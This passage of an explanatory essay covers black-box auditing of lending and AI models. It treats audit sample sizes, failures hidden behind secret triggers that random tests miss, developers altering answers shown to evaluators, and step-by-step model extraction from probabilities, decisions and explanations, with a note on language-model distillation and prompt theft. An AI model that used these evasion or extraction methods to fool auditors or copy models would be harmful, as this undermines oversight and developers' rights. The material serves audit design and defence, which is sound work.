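*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares four things a developer could give an evaluator access to: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the trained numbers) and the trained model. Data, procedures and skeletons can all reveal problems. Around 2017, Facebook's feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and its data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An early look at the training procedure might have led someone to question that weight. But the same data or skeleton can produce very different models. The skeleton of the invented scorecard is a weighted sum of income, debt ratio and late payments with a cut-off, and an evaluator who knew only that could not tell whether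 the lender would approve anybody.

An evaluator can learn how the system treats an applicant only from the trained model, and black-box access is the weakest form of access to that model. Cen and Alur argue that every evaluator should have at least black-box access. It keeps the formula secret and lets the evaluator test situations that have not come up yet. The same test also still works after the developer switches to another type of model.

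Cen and Alur don't think black-box access is always sufficient. Queries can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of their paper, summarises the opposing view of Casper and colleagues, who consider black-box access inadequate for rigorous audits, partly because it gives little overall understanding of a system and doesn't suggest how to fix a fault. Cen and Alur agree that further access often helps. But the more of a system an evaluator can see, the closer they come to being able to rebuild it, so Cen and Alur want a way to decide how much access each purpose needs. They propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test.

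### Presumed fair or presumed unfair

Let f be the model and g(f) a number that is zero or less when the model complies. If a scheme allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, then

g(f) = |approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 2| − 0.05

The null hypothesis is what the evaluator assumes until the evidence rules it out. If the evaluator assumes that the model complies, the evaluator has to prove a violation, and the developer passes whenever the evidence is thin. If the evaluator assumes that the model does not comply, the developer passes only when the evidence of compliance is strong. Cen and Alur compare this choice to a legal presumption, which determines who bears the burden of proof.

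The choice of null hypothesis also affects who wants to share data. New York City's law on hiring software requires enough data for a "statistically significant" bias audit but doesn't name a null hypothesis. If the law presumes compliance, an employer does best to share as little data as the rules allow, because the auditor can't prove much with it. A fair employer may also be unable to meet the requirement. A statistically significant result rejects the null hypothesis, and no amount of data can confirm that hypothesis with statistical significance. So if the law presumes that hiring tools are fair, an employer with a perfectly fair tool can never be sure of producing a significant result.

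Under either presumption, the evaluator can make two kinds of error. If the evaluator fails a model that complies, the lender loses a good model and some applicants may be denied a loan. If the evaluator passes a model that does not comply, most of the applicants it harms will never find out. A standard test limits the probability of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis to a chosen level, usually 5%, while the probability of the opposite error depends on the sample. Presuming non-compliance therefore limits the probability of a wrongful pass. Developers will dislike this presumption, but a certificate is supposed to mean that somebody has demonstrated compliance, which is a reason to adopt it.

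### The arithmetic of a sample

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any model. If the evaluator draws m applicants at random and independently from a group, then

P(|measured rate − true rate| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for m gives

m = ln(40) / (2t²)

An error of at most 5 percentage points (t = 0.05) requires m = 738 applicants. An estimated gap between two groups includes the sampling error of both, so the same inequality requires twice as many applicants from each group.

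| Largest error allowed | Queries per group, one approval rate | Queries per group, gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 1,476 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 9,223 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 36,889 |

Making the answer five times as accurate takes 25 times as many queries. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the population or the complexity of the model. Hoeffding's inequality gives a higher number than is usually needed. With the bell-curve approximation that pollsters use, about 385 queries are enough to estimate an approval rate to within 5 points, and 9,604 to within 1 point.

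These margins can determine whether a lender passes. Suppose the scheme allows a gap of 5 points, and the evaluator submits 1,476 applicants from each group and measures a gap of 8. The true gap could be between 3 and 13 points, so an evaluator who presumes compliance has to pass the lender. If the measured gap were 3 points, the true one could be as large as 8, and an evaluator who presumes non-compliance would have to refuse the certificate. With 36,889 applicants from each group, the margin shrinks to 1 point, and under either presumption the lender would fail with a measured gap of 8 and pass with a measured gap of 3.

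An evaluator can sometimes use fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes such a method for language models. It computes the range of fairness values still consistent with the answers so far, then selects further queries from a fixed pool to narrow that range. Knowing the model's form reduces the number of queries far more. For a linear scorecard like the invented lender's, four well-chosen applications are enough, provided the lender returns the score.

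### Rare harms and small groups

Even if an evaluator finds no failures, they can estimate an upper limit on how common rare failures could be. If a model fails on a share p of applications, the chance of seeing no failure in m random queries is (1 − p)^m. For 3,000 queries, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so an evaluator who finds no failures can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3/m.

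A bound of one failure in a thousand may not be low enough. A lender with 500,000 applications a year could pass this test and still mishandle nearly 500 of them. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million queries without a failure. That might be feasible if a computer can recognise each failure, such as a score that falls when income rises and nothing else changes, but not if a person has to judge every answer.

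New York's rules call for results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Seven ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 combinations. If the evaluator measures each with 95% confidence, there can be about a one-in-two chance that at least one result falls outside its margin of error. Cen and Alur list this problem, called multiple testing, among the limits of their approach. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the 14 groups corrects for it with a fairly modest increase in queries, from 738 per group to 1,266, or 17,724 in all.

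It is harder to find enough real applicants to test. If a group makes up 1% of 5,000 past applicants, the file contains only 50 of them, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 19 percentage points. Sending the same 50 applications again doesn't reduce that margin. New York's rules also forbid the auditor to guess a candidate's race or sex when the record omits it, and allow invented test data only when there are too few real records. Invented applicants can make up the shortfall, but the result then depends on how realistic they are.

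*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares two ways of auditing many groups. Direct estimation, the approach in the table, needs roughly in proportion to k/ε² queries for k groups and an accuracy of ε. The evaluator can instead reconstruct the model and measure the copy, as in a "Sherlock" audit. The more complex the developer's model could be, the more queries this takes, and the evaluator keeps the copy afterward.

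In their own method, the evaluator submits one applicant from each group and learns only the difference between the two decisions. For a woman and a man, the result is 1 if the lender approves only the woman, −1 if it approves only the man, and 0 if it treats them alike. A 0 could mean that the lender approved both or refused both, but the average of the results is still the gap in approval rates. Ajarra and Basu prove that selecting a limited set of such comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. A scorecard with three inputs may still be easy to recover. The protection also depends on fixing the pairing rule in advance, as Ajarra and Basu do, because an evaluator who could pair each woman with a man the lender was certain to refuse would learn the decision on every woman.

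### Failures that random tests miss

The rule of three applies to applications like the ones in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers failures that are rare in testing but common in use. For example, a developer may test a self-driving car on data with very little snow and then sell it to somebody who drives in snow almost every day.

Let ε now be the probability that a test query triggers the failure, δ the probability that a real one does, and L the harm from a triggered failure on a scale from 0 to 1. Compare a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical answers except when something triggers the failure. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the m random queries triggers it, and the evaluator sees the same answers from both models. But their true risks differ by δL. If the two models are equally likely, no estimate can have an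 average error below δL/2. Srivastava's formal bound is half as large:

expected error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

A program that approves anyone who earns exactly 60,370 dollars has a failure of this kind. If one application in 100,000 states that income, 3,000 random queries have a 97% chance of missing the fault. Such applications will not stay rare once applicants hear about the fault. If a tenth of applicants then state that income and get loans they should have been denied, the evaluator's expected error is at least 2.4 percentage points according to the bound, and nearly 5 according to the simpler argument.

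The proof is sound but rests on strong assumptions. The result matters only when δ is much larger than ε, that is, when the test applications come from a different population than the real ones. If the evaluator samples from the lender's actual applicants, and that population doesn't change, any failure the test is likely to miss will also affect few applicants. The proof also assumes that the fault doesn't affect any other answers. Trained models often fail on a range of similar inputs, so a perturbation test may find the problem. Srivastava states that the construction is a worst case and does not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

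For evaluators who choose their queries in response to earlier answers, the bound is much weaker. It guarantees an error of at most εL/4, or 0.025 percentage points for a trigger that occurs once in a thousand queries. To get a large error again, Srivastava needs a cryptographic trigger, which works only on inputs made with a secret key that the evaluator lacks. Somebody would have to plant it deliberately. (An extension of the adaptive bound to partly visible triggers contains a mistake. At the setting where it should reproduce the original result, its formula gives zero. The main bound does not depend on it.)

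Srivastava also calculates that even with white-box access and a perfect detector for the hidden trigger, an evaluator would need about 39,500 samples, some of them from real use, to estimate the risk within 5 points at 95% confidence. But an evaluator who had applications from real use and could judge the model's answers to them would need only the 738 queries given by Hoeffding's inequality. Realistic applications may therefore matter more to a certification scheme than access to the code, though white-box access would still be the quickest way to find a rule involving the figure of 60,370 dollars.

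### Testing the training procedure

Lenders retrain their models as new loans come in, and a scheme might prefer to certify the training procedure once instead of testing every version. It would then want to know about algorithmic stability, meaning that leaving one borrower out of the training data rarely changes anybody's score by much. (This differs from stability under small changes to an applicant's own data.) Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, call a training algorithm (ε, δ)-stable if

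P(|fₙ(X) − fₙ₋₁(X)| > ε) ≤ δ

Here fₙ is the model trained on n records, fₙ₋₁ is the model trained on the same records except one, and X is a new applicant. So ε is now a change in the score, and δ is the limit on how often a larger change can happen.

The evaluator in their analysis can run the training program on any data but can't read its code. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm is not stable, and the test may wrongly certify an unstable algorithm with a probability of at most α, whatever the algorithm and whatever the data. Luo and Barber prove that the probability of certifying an algorithm that really is stable is then at most

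α × ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^(B/n)

where δ* is the true frequency of large changes and B the total number of training records that the evaluator can afford to process. Suppose that α and δ are both 5%, the algorithm is perfectly stable, and the evaluator can afford 20 training runs. The bound is 14%, so even a perfect algorithm would usually be refused. It takes 59 runs before the bound stops ruling out certain success. That is no trouble for a small scorecard, but it would be for a model that takes weeks to train.

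Even with unlimited computing, the evaluator would also need nearly 60 times as many applications as one training run uses, unless the possible applications were few enough to try them all. Outcomes are less of a problem in lending, because a loan is either repaid or not and the evaluator can try both. Luo and Barber conclude that when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only way to certify stability without making assumptions. When the computing budget is small, a simple test comes close to their limit on what any black-box test can do. The evaluator trains the model on separate batches of data, with and without one record, and counts how often a score changes by more than ε.

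The result covers tests that must be valid for every possible algorithm. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms are stable, including ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. A lender who let the evaluator confirm that it used ridge regression would reveal very little, and the evaluator could rely on the proof instead of dozens of training runs. Luo and Barber suggest studying intermediate cases, such as a secret program that prepares the inputs for a simple regression whose form is known.

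### The model tested and the model in use

A developer may answer an evaluator differently from ordinary users, for instance by using a different model, and more queries then only give a more precise measure of what the evaluator was shown. Cen and Alur's claim that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice is therefore too strong, and their own list of open problems includes manipulation.

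The difference can also come from an innocent model update. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) derives minimum sample sizes for fairness audits when the model may change afterwards. Ajarra and Basu warn against judging an update by whether it gives the same answers as the old model. Many individual decisions can change while the gap between groups stays the same, so that check could void a fairness certificate unnecessarily.

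Deliberately altered answers are a worry because a few can hide a gap in approval rates between two groups. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the minimum number of altered answers is the size of the gap to be hidden multiplied by the number of test applicants in the smaller group. In an audit of 400 applicants, half from each group, two altered answers hide a gap of one percentage point. If the smaller group has only 50 applicants, one altered answer changes its approval rate by two points.

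Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, propose checking the answers against what the evaluator already knows. Suppose that the evaluator has a file of past borrowers from another source and knows who repaid. Any real model will get some of them wrong, but the evaluator can estimate how many errors to expect. If the developer alters its answers to close a gap between groups, some of them will conflict with the facts and the error rate will rise. The evaluator therefore checks that the answers are fair and also that they are accurate enough to be genuine. Formally, the plausible models are

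Hₐ = { h : L(h, Dₐ) < τ }

where Dₐ is the evaluator's file, L(h, Dₐ) the error of model h on that file, and τ the largest error the evaluator will accept.

The file of cases used to check for honesty has to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who knows Hₐ, the set of models the evaluator considers plausible, can always appear both fair and honest by giving the answers of a fair model from that set. They assume that such a model exists, since otherwise the evaluator would know without an audit that the developer was unfair. They also assume that the developer's real model is in Hₐ, so that the check never accuses an honest firm. A certification scheme can still publish its requirements.

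With a secret file, the chance of detection can be calculated geometrically. Each possible set of n answers is a point in n-dimensional space. The plausible sets form a ball of radius τ around the true outcomes, and the fair sets form a flat surface at a distance d from the ball's centre. A dishonest developer replaces its real answers with the nearest fair ones, and the evaluator detects this if the new point is outside the ball. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, so the chance of detection depends only on d/τ and n. For three queries, the chance is (d/τ)³. If d/τ is 0.1, the chance is about 20% for 100 queries and 98% for 1,000. If the true outcomes are already equal between the groups, d is zero and the check never detects manipulation, because making the answers fair does not take them further from the truth.

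The experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues were less encouraging than those figures. They trained models to predict employment from Minnesota census data, with race as the protected attribute, and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the protected attribute. They tried four ways of altering the models' answers and found that a developer could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, nearly all of the original unfairness. When they applied the accuracy check with between 100 and 5,000 queries, the gap a developer could hide shrank to zero for smiles, but not for high cheekbones or either employment model.

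They attribute this to the difficulty of the task. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models all have similar accuracy and the evaluator can set a strict threshold. On harder tasks, honest models differ more, and false answers can pass as ordinary mistakes. The theorem's assumption may also be too favourable to the evaluator. When n is large, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the calculation mostly concerns models that barely pass the accuracy check and would fail it if they gave any false answers. Repayment is hard to predict, so a credit audit would probably resemble the employment experiments more than the smile experiments.

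A better check would use the developer's own decisions. Past applicants have letters that record what the lender decided, and an evaluator could mix some of their applications into the test. In the analysis by Godinot and colleagues, if the evaluator has k such check queries among n and the developer alters m answers, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the developer can't recognise a check query. Even if q is 1, 50 check queries have only a 22% chance of catching two altered answers among 400. Godinot and colleagues therefore make the developer answer a much larger set of queries. The evaluator then retrieves the answers that count by a cryptographic method that hides which ones they are. The developer has to alter many more answers to hide the same gap, which makes detection more likely. The letters would be useful only while the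 lender still used the model that made those decisions.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) links the difficulty of an audit to the model's capacity (its ability to fit complicated patterns) and finds that black-box audits remain limited even when the regulator knows what type of model the developer uses. Other remedies tie the test to a particular model by supervising the developer's runs, as Florida does for hurricane models, or by having the developer commit cryptographically to the model beforehand.

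All these defences assume an honest evaluator. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers one who colludes with the developer and reports false results. Its system, AUDITOPUS, has several evaluators report over many rounds and compares each evaluator's new results with their earlier ones. It does not compare evaluators with each other, because that could penalise an honest one whose results happened to be unusual.

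## What can a developer lose by submitting a model for testing?

The queries used to test a model can also be used to copy it. Suppose the invented lender's model returns the probability of repayment with each decision, and an evaluator wants to know how much each input matters. She submits the refused applicant's form. Then she changes one input at a time, raising the income by 1,000 dollars, the debt-to-income ratio by 0.10 or the number of late payments by one, and keeps the others at their original values.

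| Income (thousands) | Ratio | Late payments | Probability returned | Log-odds | Change from first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4502 | −0.20 | |
| 61 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4626 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.3543 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.3100 | −0.80 | −0.60 |

The evaluator converts each probability p to log-odds using ln(p / (1 − p)). The last column then gives her the lender's secret weights, which are 0.05 per thousand dollars of income, −0.4 per tenth of the ratio (so −4 for a whole unit) and −0.6 per late payment. Subtracting the three inputs' contributions from the first row's log-odds gives the constant, −0.20 − 3 + 1.6 + 0.6 = −1. Her notes from an ordinary perturbation test now contain the whole formula.

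### Scores, decisions and explanations

The lender could return only "approved" or "refused". The evaluator can then search for the income at which the decision changes. With a ratio of 0.40 and one late payment, it is 64,000 dollars. If she halves the range with each query, she needs about 18 queries to find that figure to the nearest dollar among incomes up to 200,000. A second search with a ratio of 0.50 gives 72,000, and a third with two late payments gives 76,000. So an extra 0.10 on the ratio costs an applicant 8,000 dollars of income and a late payment costs 12,000, and the lender approves anyone whose income in thousands is at least

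20 + 80 × ratio + 12 × late payments

About 54 queries have revealed every decision the lender will make, but not the probabilities, because doubling all the formula's weights would change the probabilities without changing the decisions. A competitor who wanted to set interest rates according to risk would still need those probabilities.

Explanations can reveal more about a model than scores do. If the lender lists what each input contributed to the log-odds (3 from income, −1.6 from the ratio, and so on), a single reply reveals the formula, because the applicant can divide each contribution by the input she supplied. The lender might instead tell her which change to one input would have led to approval, such as changing the ratio to 0.35. Each such reply gives her a point exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal, and three well-chosen points can replace the 54 queries. A general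 reason like "too many late payments" reveals much less.

| What the lender returns | Replies needed | What the copier gets |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each input | 1 | the full formula |
| Probability | 4 | the full formula |
| Change that would bring approval | 3 | every decision, no probabilities |
| Decision only | about 54 | every decision, no probabilities |

Rounding the probabilities makes a model harder to copy, but an evaluator can overcome this by making larger changes to the inputs. With two decimal places, the four probabilities become 0.45, 0.46, 0.35 and 0.31, and the evaluator would calculate an income weight of 0.040 and a constant of −0.35, both badly wrong. If the second query instead raises income to 100,000 dollars and the third raises the ratio to 0.80, the rounded replies give weights of 0.0504, −4.04 and −0.60 and a constant of −1.01, all close to the true values.

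An evaluator who is testing stability can't take bigger steps, because small changes are the point of the test. An extra 200 dollars of income raises the applicant's probability from 0.450 to 0.453, and the lender would report 0.45 both times. So rounding hurts this evaluator more than it hurts the copier. (It makes no difference to a comparison of approval rates, which uses only the decisions.)

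A limit on queries works no better for a model this small. To stop someone who sees only decisions from copying the model, the lender would have to allow fewer than about 54 queries, but a tester can estimate an approval rate only to within 19 percentage points from 50 random applicants.

### From scorecards to language models

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that models on commercial services could be copied by querying them. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, which charged per query, and then copied them through queries alone. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 queries are enough to copy it if the service returns probabilities. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on, so a model that was expensive to build can be cheap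 to copy.

Amazon's service sorted numeric inputs into bands before weighting them, as many credit scorecards do, which made copying a model a little harder. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bands by moving one input until the output jumped. Copying a model that predicted income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. To copy a decision tree that BigML had trained on the German credit data, they used the confidence value in each reply to identify which branch an application had followed, then varied the inputs to find where the branches divided.

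| Model copied | Service returned | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regressions (average) | probabilities | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic regressions (average) | decisions only | 827 | over 99% |
| Decision tree, German credit data | decision and confidence | 1,150 | 100% |
| Small neural network | probabilities | 2,225 | 98.7% |
| Small neural network | probabilities | 11,125 | over 99.9% |
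| Small neural networks (average) | decisions only | 108,200 | 99.2% |

An older method, which searches for the decision boundary like the 54 queries above, needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy the logistic regressions, 50 times as many as with probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places did not protect regressions with several possible outcomes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than copying from decisions alone. Rounding protected most of the decision trees better, because it gave different branches the same confidence value.

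Measuring a gap in approval rates to within 5 points takes 2,952 queries by Hoeffding's inequality. If the model returns probabilities with its decisions, an audit of that size could yield a good copy of the small neural network. That network returned five probabilities per query, one for each outcome, so a lender's network with two outcomes would reveal less per query. If the model returns only decisions, the audit would measure the gap equally well but fall far short of the 108,200 queries in the table. This is a good reason to collect only decisions when a scheme measures only approval rates.

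A copier usually has to know or guess the model's type. Tramèr and colleagues suggest fitting several types to the same portion of the replies and keeping the one that best predicts the rest. A copy can also expose the training data. Some models include training records in their formulas, and the researchers recovered recognisable images of the handwritten digits used to train one of them. A lender's training records would be its borrowers' files.

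Large language models have far too many parameters for anyone to solve for them this way, although *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of production language models in 2024. Copiers more often use distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on a stronger model's answers. They may also target the prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) treats prompt theft as a separate kind of attack. Such theft would matter to a lender that had put its credit policy into a prompt.

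*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of distillation and ten defences, using models with public weights. Most tests gave the copier 1,000 queries. One method produced a student that was nearly the best at solving tasks but the worst at imitating the original's answers, so a competitor can gain useful abilities without getting a faithful copy. Two of the four methods tested with up to 10,000 queries produced less accurate students as the number of queries rose. The accuracy figures are a poor measure of how much a student learned, because the small model in that comparison was already capable before it saw any of the answers.

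Programs that look for suspicious queries might block an evaluator and let a competitor through. In tests, they detected an attack that writes its own templates and follow-up questions, but largely missed one that drew ordinary-looking questions from a fixed pool. A perturbation test looks much less natural than the second attack because it sends the same application over and over with one change.

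Other defences alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. Liu and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the copier's method. Altering the answers would also spoil the audit, unless ordinary customers received the altered answers too. A third approach hides a signal in the answers that should reappear in any model trained on them, but the signal did not survive training consistently. A developer who suspected an evaluator of passing the answers to a rival would therefore have trouble proving it.

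The US and Chinese governments now disagree publicly about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials defended the technique as standard practice, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it.

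A limit on queries per account would not have stopped a copier with 24,000 accounts. But 16 million exchanges is thousands of times more than a typical audit needs. A few thousand test queries can reveal a whole scorecard, though they would probably transfer only a small part of a large language model's abilities.

### What the law protects once a regulator has seen the model

Showing a model to a regulator in confidence does not normally end its status as a trade secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive leaves in force any law that requires firms to disclose information to authorities, and it treats such disclosure as lawful. The developer therefore can't sue the regulator for obtaining the secret and has to rely on rules about what the regulator may then do with it.

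In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from people who request government records. A criminal statute punishes federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authority. The Supreme Court added a constitutional protection in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that pesticide makers had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that trade secrets can be property. If the agency had promised confidentiality and then published the data, or used them to assess a rival's product, it might owe compensation. But a company that submitted data when the law already allowed such uses had no claim. Much of a developer's protection therefore depends on the terms in force when it submits the model.

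Trade secret law offers weaker protection against the other route, copying through queries. It has traditionally allowed a competitor to buy a product and take it apart, and copying a scorecard from its answers looks similar. American courts have set a limit, however. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a hacker hired by a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a service that anyone could query for free. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation even though each quote was public. It would be much harder to bring a case over four queries to a lender.

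Developers' terms of service also often ban copying and automated queries, and these bans apply to evaluators too. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* lists such terms among the legal barriers to public-interest auditing, along with copyright and the US computer misuse statute. It recommends safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith. Journalists and academics need this protection, unlike regulators with statutory powers.

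### European rules on explanations and source code

The Court of Justice of the European Union had to balance secrecy against explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the case of the refused phone contract. Under its judgment of 27 February 2025, the company owed the customer an explanation but not its algorithm. The Court thought the formula alone would explain little, because few people could understand it. It suggested that the company might tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is what a perturbation test measures.

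Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court rejected that rule and required the data protection authority or a court to decide case by case. This keeps the disputed material away from competitors during the review, but it relies on whoever decides being able to judge what a formula reveals.

The kind of explanation the Court suggested still reveals a little about a model. A competitor who gathered three suitable letters from the invented lender could reconstruct every decision. Doing the same for a model with dozens of inputs would take many more letters, so the risk is greatest for the simplest models.

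The EU's AI Act restricts authorities' access to the source code of "high-risk" systems, which include those that score individuals' creditworthiness. Under Article 74, an authority gets full access to the developer's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. It can get the source code only if it gives reasons and the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Tests and checks based on the data and documentation must also have been exhausted or proved insufficient (Article 74(13)).

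This order suits a developer whose most valuable secret is its code, but it suits a lender less well, because the authority may see the loan records before the code. The invented lender's code is one line, while its records took years to collect, and anyone who had them could re-estimate the weights.

Article 78 requires authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. After a perturbation test, they should delete the log of queries and replies as well as any files the developer handed over, since the log may reveal the formula.

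The confidentiality duty has applied since 2 August 2025 and the access rules since 2 August 2026. The requirements against which an authority would check a credit-scoring system were also due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves them to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, authorities have little use for the power to demand a lender's source code until then, because the first condition for using it refers to those requirements.

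### The fight over trading firms' source code

Secrecy is worth a great deal in algorithmic trading, and a proposal to give US regulators access to firms' source code led to a public dispute. In November 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required firms that traded by algorithm to keep their source code in a repository and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court.

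Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable property and that a leak or hack at the agency could destroy its value overnight. The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016 so that staff would need either a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners to obtain the code. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo, who dissented, thought this still gave firms too little protection. He became the agency's chairman the next year, and the proposal went no further. The CFTC formally withdrew it in 2020 and instead adopted broad principles that require exchanges to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading.

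The EU took another approach in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018 and concentrates on how trading algorithms behave. A firm must test an algorithm separately from the live market and check that it works with the exchange's systems. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits, for example on the number and value of its orders. As part of a yearly review, the firm must run stress tests with twice the highest number of messages and trading volume of the previous six months. It must also have a "kill" function that cancels all its outstanding orders at once.

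None of this requires anyone outside the firm to read the code. Under a companion regulation, exchanges must require their members to certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid causing disorder (the ISO standard would call this a declaration). European supervisors can also demand descriptions of a firm's strategies and further information about its systems, so the contrast with Regulation AT is not absolute.

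Behavioural tests suit this field because the main danger, a flood of unintended orders, is visible from outside. They are less useful for working out afterwards why an algorithm went wrong or whether somebody designed it to manipulate prices, so an investigator may well need the code. But reading the code can also miss faults. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after it failed to install new software on one of its eight servers, which then ran an old function and sent out millions of orders. An inspector who had read only the new code would have found nothing wrong. Limits on orders and a working kill function would have reduced the loss, whatever the cause.

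### Do developers claim too much secrecy?

Developers have a reasonable case for secrecy. Tschider (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, explains that other forms of intellectual property often don't protect algorithms made by AI, so developers rely on trade secrecy, which disclosure could destroy. She adds that outsiders may learn little from the algorithm itself, because even its makers often can't explain it. She proposes that developers disclose how they built and trained the system, and that outsiders test it as a black box. This compromise suits a large model better than a scorecard, because black-box testing can reveal a scorecard completely.

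Critics mainly complain that companies use the same argument to keep harmless or embarrassing information secret. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argues that intellectual property can prevent civil rights law from dealing with discrimination by algorithms, and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. In *The Weaponization of Trade Secret Law*, Chan (2024) discusses Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison partly based on a risk score from the program COMPAS. Loomis wanted to know whether the program was accurate and how it used his gender. The state's supreme court treated the program as a trade secret and refused him access.

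Chan draws a line with the help of *Tabor v. Hoffman*, a New York case of 1889. A manufacturer sold its pumps openly but kept secret the patterns from which it made them. The court protected the patterns, because a competitor could work them out from a pump only through costly experiments. Chan derives three rules from this:

- an invention is a valuable secret if competitors would find it difficult to reverse engineer;
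- it is not one if they could do so easily;
- the materials they need for reverse engineering are not secrets themselves.

Under these rules, the source code of COMPAS is a trade secret, but its training data, its error rates and a description of its method are not. Chan points out that ProPublica's journalists did not need the code to test the program. Using public records and the scores of more than 11,000 defendants, they found that its predictions were correct about 64% of the time and that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high-risk.

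The argument is strong for error rates, because a developer who publishes how often its model is wrong for each group gives competitors almost nothing to copy. It is weaker for inputs and outputs. Chan expects reverse engineering to remain difficult even for someone who has both, but four pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to reverse engineer the invented scorecard. Under Chan's second rule, a scorecard that anyone could query for scores might not be a protected secret. A lender's loan records are often its main investment, so treating them as mere materials would deprive the lender of more than that word suggests. A court can sometimes avoid the choice by limiting who sees the information. In 2021, a federal court required the developer of COMPAS to hand over underlying data in a lawsuit, under an order that kept the data confidential.

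Other legal scholars question whether the developer's investment needs so much protection. Society tolerates trade secrets partly because competitors can eventually reverse engineer a product, which takes time roughly in proportion to what the invention cost. But a lender sends its decisions individually to thousands of applicants, so competitors seldom see enough of them to reverse engineer the model. The lender may also have collected its data cheaply as a by-product of lending. Its secret could then last far longer than its investment would justify. These scholars add that secrecy can also help a firm hide a bad model.

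Their remedy is to release information in stages and to different audiences. Every developer would first publish its model's decisions by group and its error profile, meaning how often the model wrongly refuses and wrongly approves people in each group. If the figures showed a large, unexplained disparity, the developer would have to reveal more, such as where its data came from or which inputs the model uses. The most sensitive details would go only to an auditor, an expert agency or a court, under a duty of confidence. If a developer said it had no error profile, a regulator would have reason to forbid the model's use.

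Most of the useful facts about a scorecard can't be used to reconstruct its weights, so a developer doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In lending, however, some of those facts are hard to establish. A lender can count wrongful approvals because it sees who repaid, but it has to estimate wrongful refusals because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender would also be the one choosing how to make that estimate. Limiting who sees the information also doesn't remove the conflict of interest of an auditor paid by the developer.

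### Unfair competition without copying

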